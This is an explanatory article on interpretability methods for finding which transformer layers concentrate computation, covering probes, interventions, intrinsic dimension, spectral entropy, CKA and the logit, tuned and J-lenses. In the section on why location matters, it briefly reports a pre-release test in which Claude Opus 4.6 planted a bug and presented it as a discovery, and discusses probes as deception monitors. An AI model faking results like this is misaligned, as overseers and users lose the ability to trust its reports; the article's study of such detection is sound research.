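# How to find the layers where a transformer's computation is concentrated

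## What it would mean for computation to be concentrated in some layers

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. The layers share the same design, but each has its own learned weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have measured these layers one at a time and often report that a run of layers in the middle differs from the layers before and after it. Many of them take this as a sign that the important computation happens in those middle layers. Whether it is such a sign depends on what it means for computation to happen in a layer, and a transformer's design allows several meanings.

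### How text passes through the layers

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a long list of numbers) for each. Every layer then reads from these vectors, by multiplying them by learned matrices, and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

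Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier positions in the text. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms what has gathered at the position. Both parts add their results to the stream. If hₗ is the stream after layer l, and Δₗ₊₁ is everything the next layer adds, the update is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Δₗ₊₁

The activation at layer l is the value of hₗ at one position for one input. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability of coming next to tokens with higher scores.

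Since layers only add, the final stream of a 64-layer model is the starting vector plus 64 updates: h₆₄ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₆₄. Elhage and colleagues point out that information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it by writing its negative. If a researcher finds a fact in the activation at layer 40, layer 8 may have written it, and layer 40 may have had no part in it.

Models have different numbers of layers. The standard version of BERT has 12, and GPT-3 has 96. To compare models, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the total. In a 64-layer model, layer 16 is at 25% depth (L25 for short), layer 32 is at L50, and L38 to L92 covers roughly layers 24 to 59. Layers at the same relative depth in two models may still do different jobs.

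A layer profile is one statistic plotted against depth, with one value per layer. When a profile has a plateau, hump or trough, a researcher may single out the adjacent layers that form it. These layers are called a band. The first layer in the band is its onset, and the last is its end.

### Four claims in one phrase

Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The answer is 8. To produce it as the very next token, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to a leg count without writing anything down in between. Someone who holds that this computation happens in the middle layers could be making any of four claims:

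- Distinctiveness: activations in those layers have different statistics from activations elsewhere.
- Readability: a researcher can recover the relevant information, such as "spider", from activations in those layers.
- Dependence: the answer changes if a researcher removes or alters what those layers do or carry.
- Contribution: those layers make most of the change that turns the prompt into the answer.

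Different measurements can correctly give different answers about where computation is concentrated, as an imaginary 64-layer model shows. Suppose that layers 14 to 20 derive "spider" from the words about webs, layers 34 to 40 retrieve the leg count, and the last ten layers raise the score of "8" above its rivals. If no layer deletes "spider", it is readable from layer 20 to the end of the network, even though nothing uses it in the last two dozen layers. A researcher who replaces "spider" with "ant" in the stream gets the answer 6 anywhere between layers 20 and 33, but still gets 8 after layer 40. One who deletes layers finds that the answer depends on layers 14 to 20 and 34 to 40, and perhaps on none in between. One who adds up each layer's contribution to the score of "8" finds the largest contributions in the last ten. A statistic averaged over thousands of other texts may jump at layer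 24 for reasons unrelated to this question.

Distinctiveness is the easiest claim to establish, but on its own it is the weakest evidence that computation is concentrated. Some measurements change with depth because of the architecture. For instance, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that the length of the residual-stream vector should grow in later layers because every layer adds to it. Activation size can therefore rise steeply with depth even if the work is spread evenly across the layers.

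Researchers usually measure readability with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from activations. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains that high accuracy can mean that the activations are rich in information or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images, a probe with access to the full activation distinguished tasks with 100% accuracy at every layer. The probe's accuracy therefore did not single out any layer, whereas interventions in the same model had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

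Even a sound probe with a clear peak in accuracy can point to the wrong layer, because information can be easiest to read where changing it has almost no effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of conversations about research planning, with speakers at four levels of expertise who never stated their credentials. Probes identified the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference between the activations of two dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise, and added it to the residual stream at one layer. On a scale where 1 means the difference arrives in full at the last layer, the effect was 0.01 when they added it at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward.

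Part of that rise is probably built into the measure, since a difference added near the end has fewer layers in which to fade. The study also covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues. But these limitations don't easily explain the near-zero effect at the best-reading layer, and other work finds the same gap between what can be read from a layer and what affects the output. *Verbalizable Representations* gives an example in which the layers stay fixed and only the task varies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable in its activations whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" there changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Whether a layer's content affects the output therefore depends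 partly on the task.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer activations that drove the predicted count even though probes could barely read the count from them. Choosing a band of layers only by how well probes can read the count would leave those layers out.

Dependence and contribution are easier to confuse, because researchers test both by intervening on the model. Altering the residual stream at layer 40 changes what layers 41 to 64 receive, which tests whether they use that information. Deleting layer 40's update tests whether the model needs what that layer adds. When the Anthropic researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that later computation uses "spider", but it doesn't show which layers worked out "spider". Across 50 two-step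 questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

Contribution has a simple arithmetical form. Let u be the row of the unembedding that belongs to "8". Apart from a final rescaling, the score of "8" is

u·h₀ + u·Δ₁ + u·Δ₂ + … + u·Δ₆₄

with one term for each layer. A large term shows that a layer pushed directly towards "8". A layer that worked out "spider" may have a term near zero, however, because its effect reaches the score only through what later layers make of it. Deleting layers has the opposite blind spot. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a hypothesis on which many components can do the same job, and the earliest one to pick up the signal does it. Delete that component and another takes over, so the answer survives and the deleted component appears idle, although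 in the normal run it did the work.

### Why the location matters

The right layer to use depends on the purpose. A probe needs a layer where the information is readable. Steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behavior, needs a layer where later layers will act on the addition. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, reading works best once the representation is fully separable, while steering generally works best earlier, before the output token is fixed. A formula that multiplies the information already present by the room left to amplify it predicted the best steering layer exactly in a Qwen model and to within one layer in Phi-4. It failed for MiniCPM, where steering peaked late, so it cannot yet be applied to a new model without testing.

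Safety monitoring raises the same problem with higher stakes. In one pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The Anthropic team could read "fake" from the model's intermediate activations before any word suggesting deception appeared in its text. A monitor at the right depth might catch such deception early. But *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that a probe for truthfulness may rely on features that the model does not use. The paper breaks a probe down into features and switches groups of them off. Switching off features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behavior nearly three times as often as switching off those that best matched the probe's weights.

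People who want smaller and faster models also care where computation is concentrated, because a layer that adds little is a candidate for removal. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer other than the first barely raised a model's prediction error. Because the layers were deleted one at a time, this result doesn't show that they can all be removed together.

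Another reason to locate computation is scientific interest in how a model reasons without writing out its steps. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 directly. *Verbalizable Representations* finds that the intermediate values and the answer become the top readout in the order the calculation requires, with 21 at around L71, 42 about eight points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Reporting a single band of layers would hide most of this sequence.

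### From BERT to the workspace band

Researchers first looked for special layers by testing what information they could read from each one. Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT layer by layer in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) and found the traditional steps of language analysis in the expected sequence: parts of speech, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch and a multilingual model, but information about parts of speech was spread over more layers than its peak suggested. The logit lens, also from 2020, needs no trained probe. It applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation, so a researcher can read the activation as a ranking of words.

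Later studies used interventions. In 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing, which restores single activations in a run with a corrupted input, and found a strong effect for factual statements around layer 15 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in eight models and proposed four stages of inference that together span a model's full depth. The fullest recent case is the workspace band, described in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues used a new lens to locate a band from about L38 to L92 in Claude models, and argued that it holds the concepts a model can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents this work for general readers. The argument combines layer statistics, what can be read from the layers, and interventions,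 so the four claims have to be kept separate when assessing it.

A sensible study of such a band starts by measuring every layer, including those expected to be uninteresting, because a band stands out only against its neighbors. Researchers then set the band's edges by a rule that someone else could apply, and intervene inside and outside the band to learn whether the output depends on those layers more than on others. If the interventions support the band, they try to explain why it exists. Finally, they check the result on held-out data, which played no part in choosing the statistic, the edges or the interventions, because with dozens of layers and many possible statistics, some run of layers will look special by chance.

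## Measuring the shape of activations at each layer

Measuring the shape of activations is the way to look for a band that takes the least work, since it requires no trained probe or intervention. A researcher runs many texts through the model, records the residual stream after every layer, and treats the vectors from each layer as a cloud of points. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the cloud lies in a 4,096-dimensional space. The layer profile then shows how a number describing the cloud's shape changes from layer to layer.

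The choice of points matters as much as the choice of statistic. A cloud can contain the last token of many prompts, so each point represents a whole text, or all the tokens of one prompt, so each point represents one token in context. Some researchers average all the tokens of a text into one point, and others pool tokens from many texts. These clouds can have very different shapes at the same layer of the same model, so claims about the middle layers are hard to compare without knowing which kind of cloud each claim is based on.

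### How TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. It can be far smaller than the length of the vectors. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional ball, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because an ant on the sheet can walk in only two independent directions.

TwoNN (short for "two nearest neighbors") estimates this number from distances alone:

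1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbor and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest neighbor.
2. Divide them to get the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is never below 1.
3. Take the natural logarithm of μ and average it over all points.
4. Divide 1 by that average to get the estimated dimension d.

An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

The method works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Suppose that the density of points is constant in the small region around one of them. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to r^d. The nearest neighbor can lie anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest, with equal chances for equal volumes. The probability that it lies within a fraction 1/μ of that ball's radius is therefore (1/μ)^d. This is also the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds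 μ, so the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

This is a Pareto distribution, under which the average of ln μ is exactly 1/d. In two dimensions, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbor at least 41% farther away than the nearest. In 20 dimensions, that median gap shrinks to 3.5% because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

Researchers can also rearrange the formula as −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d·ln μ, plot the left side against ln μ, and take the slope of the line as d. Either way, the density has to be constant only as far as each point's second-nearest neighbor, so the method works well on curved and uneven clouds. Duplicate points cause problems because they make r₁ zero. Fine-grained noise can also raise the estimate, since the method uses only the closest points. A generalization called GRIDE compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbor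 with the distance to the k-th, which is the same as TwoNN when k = 1. Researchers raise k until the estimate stops changing.

### The peak in intrinsic dimension

An early survey of large transformers, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), covered proteins and images but not text. It averaged the tokens of each protein sequence or image into one point, then used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension at every layer. In the protein model ESM-2, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers and rose again at the end. In the image model iGPT, the peak was similarly high, but intrinsic dimension then fell only to about 22, at around 40% depth.

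The low-dimensional layers after the peak held the most useful content. Valeriani and colleagues measured the overlap between a protein's nearest neighbors and its distant evolutionary relatives. It rose to about 0.8 in these layers and was only 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Their results for language were preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, the dimension profile had three peaks and two dips, and sentences grouped most clearly by sentiment at the first dip.

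In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. They took 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus, kept only the last token's activations, and estimated the dimension of those activations with GRIDE on groups of 10,000 sequences. In four models, the dimension rose at about layer 6 or 7 and stayed high until around layer 20, or from roughly 20% to 60% of depth. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the end, which in OLMo-7B was as high as the first.

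Two controls make it unlikely that the main peak comes from the architecture alone. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the same corpora, dimension stayed low throughout the network. The peak was also absent from Pythia-6.9B at the start of training and grew across later checkpoints. The peak therefore reflects something that trained models do with coherent text, and Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a phase in which the model first forms an abstract representation of its input.

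That reading conflicts with the one from protein and image models, where abstract content was clearest after the peak, once dimension had fallen. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked for content among nearest neighbors, whereas their own probes were trained classifiers. Neither group reports running both procedures on the same language models, so it is still unclear whether the richest layers are at the peak or just after it.

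A paper from October 2026 gives a dimension for every layer, which makes the profile easy to inspect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, trained language models in which most layers replace the single MLP with hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. They pooled tokens from held-out texts, kept 5,000 at random, and applied TwoNN. They fitted the slope after discarding the largest 10% of the ratios. In the 12-layer model with 3.4 billion parameters, dimension climbed from 2.1 after the first layer to 14.1 at 58% depth and ended at 10.0. In the 16-layer model with 8 billion parameters, the peak was 15.0 at 56% depth. Wang and colleagues also followed a separate 8-billion-parameter training run:

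| Layer (of 16) | Final 8B model | Separate run, step 2,000 | Separate run, step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| 11 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| 13 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |

The hump is already there at step 2,000, a tenth of the way to the last checkpoint, so the model does not need long training to develop it. The separate run peaked at layer 10 or 11 instead of layer 9, and neighboring layers near the peak differ by only a few tenths. With one value per layer and no error bars, the table supports the claim that dimension is highest in the middle layers much better than it supports a claim about which layer is highest.

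"High-dimensional" is also relative here. The peak of 15 dimensions is well above the first layer's 2 but far below the 1,280 numbers in each of this model's vectors.

### Spectral entropy and the valley in the middle

Spectral entropy describes the whole cloud at once instead of looking at close neighbors. Stack the activations into a matrix with one row per point. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the cloud extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of the total that belongs to direction j is

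pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is zero if all the points lie along one direction, and highest if every direction has an equal share. Taking the exponential of H turns it into an effective rank, which is the number of equally important directions that would give the same entropy. (Definitions vary slightly between papers.)

If a cloud extends in 100 directions and each holds 1% of the variance, its effective rank is 100. Suppose instead that one direction holds 90% and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally. The large direction then contributes 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.095 to the entropy, and the small ones together contribute 0.1 × ln(990) ≈ 0.690. The total is 0.785, so the effective rank is e^0.785 ≈ 2.2, even though the cloud still extends in 100 directions.

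The p values are shares of variance only if the researcher first subtracts the average activation. The studies of the entropy valley define entropy on the raw vectors, so their p values are shares of total squared length. An offset shared by all tokens then counts as a dominant direction, even though it doesn't distinguish one token from another.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed this entropy over all the tokens in a single prompt. On Wikipedia text, the entropy of Pythia-410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end. They call this dip a compression valley. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the valley was deeper in larger models and deepened during training. BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position, kept high entropy throughout. Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, had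 a flatter profile than Pythia. An image transformer that predicts patches one after another also had a valley, but four other vision models did not, so Skean and colleagues attributed the valley to training on next-item prediction.

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside the layers. The outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed before the model added them to the residual stream, and entropy dropped markedly after the addition. They interpret this as residual connections filtering out noise. A simpler possibility is that the stream already contains something very large, which would affect any measurement of the stream but not measurements of the separate outputs.

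Their best-known result comes from using each layer's activations as text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts for uses such as classification and clustering) and scoring them on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. This is good evidence that the final layer is a poor default for embeddings. The evidence that compression makes the middle layers good is weaker, because the advantage also held for BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable valley.

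### Comparing layers with CKA

Intrinsic dimension and entropy each describe a layer with a single number, but two layers with the same number can arrange the texts differently. Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019 to compare these arrangements.

To compare two layers, a researcher records both layers' activations for the same n inputs, in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtracts the mean from each column. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives an n-by-n table of how similar each pair of inputs is at one layer, and Y gives a matching table for the other. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

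CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the layers arrange the inputs identically up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the two arrangements have no linear relation. If each layer had only one number per input, CKA would be the squared correlation between those numbers.

Comparing every pair of layers in a 64-layer model this way gives a 64-by-64 matrix of similarity scores, which researchers usually display as a heat map. The matrix is symmetric, with 1s on the diagonal. A bright square along the diagonal means a run of adjacent layers arranges the inputs in nearly the same way, and a sharp edge on the square means the arrangement changes quickly there. Three clean squares would suggest an early, a middle and a late group of layers.

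Neighboring layers resemble each other even if nothing special happens in either, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A heatmap of layer similarity will therefore always be somewhat bright near the diagonal. A steady drift through the network can also look like blocks if the color scale has a few abrupt steps. To check whether a boundary is real, one can plot only the similarity scores between adjacent layers. A real boundary should appear as a dip, while a steady drift gives a flat line.

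Cheng and colleagues compared layers with several such measures. They preferred information imbalance, which finds each input's nearest neighbor at layer A and measures how close the two inputs are at layer B. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, but it is symmetric, while information imbalance can show that layer A contains the neighborhood structure of layer B but not the reverse. Inputs that were neighbors at the intrinsic-dimension peak were often far apart at the first layer, and different models resembled each other most consistently at their peaks. Valeriani and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of nearest neighbors that two consecutive layers have in common. In protein models, this share was about half through the first 40% of the layers. In the larger protein models, it was above 90% in the low-dimensional middle layers, so the arrangement of inputs changed least there.

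CKA can compare any two sets of vectors for the same items, including vectors that aren't activations. For example, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the vectors of the lens they used to identify the workspace band.

### How the middle can be both high-dimensional and compressed

According to the intrinsic-dimension studies of language models, activations in the middle spread over more directions than elsewhere. According to the entropy studies, they collapse onto very few. Pythia appears in both groups, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The clouds, however, are different:

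| Study | Points in the cloud | Statistic | Finding for the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | One averaged vector per protein or image | TwoNN | Low, after an early peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of each 20-token sequence | GRIDE | High, from about 20% to 60% depth in most models |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 tokens pooled from many texts | TwoNN | High, with a peak at 56% to 58% depth |
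| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Spectral entropy | Low |

Only the entropy study puts all the tokens of one prompt in a single cloud, so only its clouds are sure to include the prompt's first token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that this token produces the valley. Many models begin each text with a special token that carries no meaning of its own. In the middle layers, this token's activation can grow to a thousand or more times its earlier length, which is called a massive activation.

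Their proof takes only a few steps. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The value σ₁² is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. Pick the direction in which the first token points. It captures all of M, plus some fraction α of R, depending on how far the other tokens happen to point the same way. So σ₁² is at least M + αR, and the share of the largest direction is

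p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's activation has length 1,000 while the other 999 have length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999. Even with α = 0, one direction holds 99.9% of the total, and the effective rank cannot exceed about 1.015, however much the other 999 activations differ from one another.

The same outlier would barely change the TwoNN estimate. It would contribute only one of a thousand values of ln μ, and that value would be close to zero because the outlier's two nearest neighbors are almost equally far away. A cloud can therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 15 but an effective rank of about 1. This problem doesn't arise in the data of Cheng and colleagues, which uses the last token of each 20-token sequence and so excludes the first.

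The measurements fit the proof closely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and ran six of them on 7,500 grade-school math problems. Entropy fell at the layer where the first token's activation grew, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. In each model, this growth occurred at the same layer regardless of the prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. In that model's compressed layers, the proof's upper limit on entropy almost equaled the measured entropy, so the first token's large activation explains nearly all of the compression there.

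They also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, leaving the other tokens' updates alone. The first token's activation then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared only when they removed all of the stages.

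This also plausibly explains the sub-layer result from Skean and colleagues. A massive activation stays in the residual stream once it is written, so measurements of the stream include it, but measurements of what a later attention step or MLP is about to add do not.

The explanation has limits. The proof assumes one outlier. Real models can have several, but a handful would still leave the effective rank very low. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises differently, because the first token's activation has a large norm from the start and the other tokens' activations shrink. The paper also claims that massive activations cause attention sinks, where many attention heads tend to put most of their weight on the first token. Removing the massive activation eliminated the sinks in Llama 3, but in some other models the sinks remained even though the valley disappeared.

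Work from 2026 supports the link between massive activations and the entropy valley more than their link to attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations arise abruptly, within a single layer, and then keep a stable direction that reduces the diversity of representations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a different arrangement of normalization, the step that rescales activations before they enter a layer, can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place, so sinks can occur without massive activations. The link to the entropy valley is safer because it follows from arithmetic.

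An entropy valley over all the tokens of a prompt shows where one token's activation is huge, and isn't evidence that the model has compressed the words. To test for compression, one could recompute the entropy without the first token, or after scaling every activation to the same length. CKA needs the same precaution, because a massive activation present at two layers dominates both similarity tables and pushes their CKA towards 1. The middle of the heat map would then turn into a bright square regardless of what the other tokens do.

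### Why shape does not reveal cause

Even a peak that survives these checks shows only that the layer is distinctive. These statistics don't measure whether later layers can use what the layer holds. Suppose we applied the same random rotation to every activation at layer 30. All distances and singular values would stay the same, so the intrinsic dimension and spectral entropy would too, and the CKA between the original and rotated activations would be exactly 1. But the next layer's weights are tuned to particular directions, so the rotation would almost certainly ruin the model's output.

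Correlations with performance do not establish that the shape of activations shows where computation is concentrated. Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and the prediction error. They used 15 combinations of model and corpus, but only five models, which also differ in training data and design. Skean and colleagues found that several of their statistics correlate with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. But many quantities rise and fall smoothly with depth in a single network, and any two of them can correlate without one causing the other.

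Wang and colleagues used this profile to design models. They gave the low-dimensional early layers many small experts and the high-dimensional later layers fewer, larger ones, and kept the computation per layer nearly constant. For the larger model, validation loss was 2.096, against 2.104 for the better of two uniform designs and 2.109 when they reversed the allocation. Repeated runs of a baseline model varied by about 0.0015, so the differences are probably real. The experiment shows that later layers benefit more from larger experts. But the design had only two zones, shallow and deep, and a rule based on depth alone, without intrinsic dimension, would have produced almost the same model.

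The ablation in Llama 3 is also a causal experiment, but its result is about what causes the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation, then measured entropy, attention and activation length. Finding out whether the model reasons worse without the valley would require measuring its answers. Cheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their peak, and propose removing layers inside and outside it to see which ones the model can do without.

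## Reading each layer through the model's vocabulary

A lens maps an activation from any layer to a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can read the activation as a ranked list of words. This list gives some indication of what the activation is about, which the shape of a cloud of activations does not. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues located the band from L38 to L92 mainly through such readouts, so the evidence for the band depends heavily on the lens.

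### The logit lens

At the end of a normal run, the model rescales the final residual stream (the "norm" step below) and multiplies it by the unembedding, W_U. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which Bau Lab traces to an anonymous blog post titled *Interpreting GPT*, applies the same steps to the stream after layer l:

softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

The result is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing.

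*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, shows a typical set of readouts from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers in the range 15 to 30 gave vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction the unembedding uses to score it. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding scores "spider" by the first and "the" by the second. Layer 20 stores "spider" as (0, 1), and a later layer adds (1, −1), which moves it to (1, 0), so the model correctly predicts "spider". But at layer 20 the logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0, even though that layer already stores "spider".

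The assumption does little harm close to the output, where few layers remain to change the representation. It is less accurate in earlier layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes representations there as not yet rotated into output coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to arrive at "Mars" before answering "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below L58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

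### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes how to train a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ for every layer while the model's own weights stay fixed. The readout is then

softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the offset can undo a shift. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, training minimizes the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the readout and the model's final prediction.

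This objective makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but less useful for seeing the intermediate steps. If early activations already contain signs that the answer will be a color, the trained map lowers its error by outputting the most likely color. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from L38 onward. In some of these examples, the tuned lens also listed the intermediate concept, but ranked it below the predicted output.

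Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix left activations almost unchanged, and nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from the offset. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens predicted better in these layers almost entirely because it added a fixed estimate of which tokens are likely.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on cause and effect instead of prediction. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how the final residual stream would change if the activation at layer l changed slightly. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final stream per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, the table is 4,096 by 4,096.

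A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendencies with the particular use it makes of a concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over many:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the activation at layer l, and t′ is the same position or any later one. They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to a model's training data. For each sequence, they ran the model forward, then computed gradients with one backward pass for each number in the final stream. Each backward pass fills in one row of the table for each layer. In Sonnet 4.5, they targeted the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

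The lens multiplies an activation by this average and then proceeds as before:

softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

In the two-number example above, Jₗ would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), so "spider" would rank first at layer 20. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens.

Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that considers only the output at the same position can easily miss the lookup. The review notes that versions of the J-lens with this restriction beat the logit lens only slightly in the published tests, and it attributes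 the rest of the J-lens's advantage to future tokens.

The review also explains why averaged derivatives are less likely than fitted maps to show results that later layers have yet to compute. A fitted map learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including those later results, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is usually too small to trigger further computation.

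An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Let s be the strength of "spider" at some layer, equal to 10 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Later layers add s to the score of "spider". They also perform a lookup that adds s − 5 to the score of "eight" whenever s is above 5. A straight line fitted to these data has a slope of 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", because the score of "eight" rises from 0 to 5 as s goes from 0 to 10. The average derivative is also 1 for "spider", but only 0.01 for "eight", because a small change in s affects the lookup in just 1% of contexts. The fitted map would therefore rank "eight" not far behind "spider", while the J-lens would rank it far lower. The gap depends on "spider" being rare and on the lookup having a threshold. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives more general conditions under which an averaged Jacobian is close to the best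 linear readout.

In the Gemma example, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. By layer 25, its list had changed to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" about five layers later on the same prompt and model.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was neither in the input nor the expected next token. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations, but substantial on multilingual questions, order of operations, rhyme planning and typos. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts on associations and rhymes. In those two sets the next token was a period or a newline, so predicting it well didn't help find the concept.

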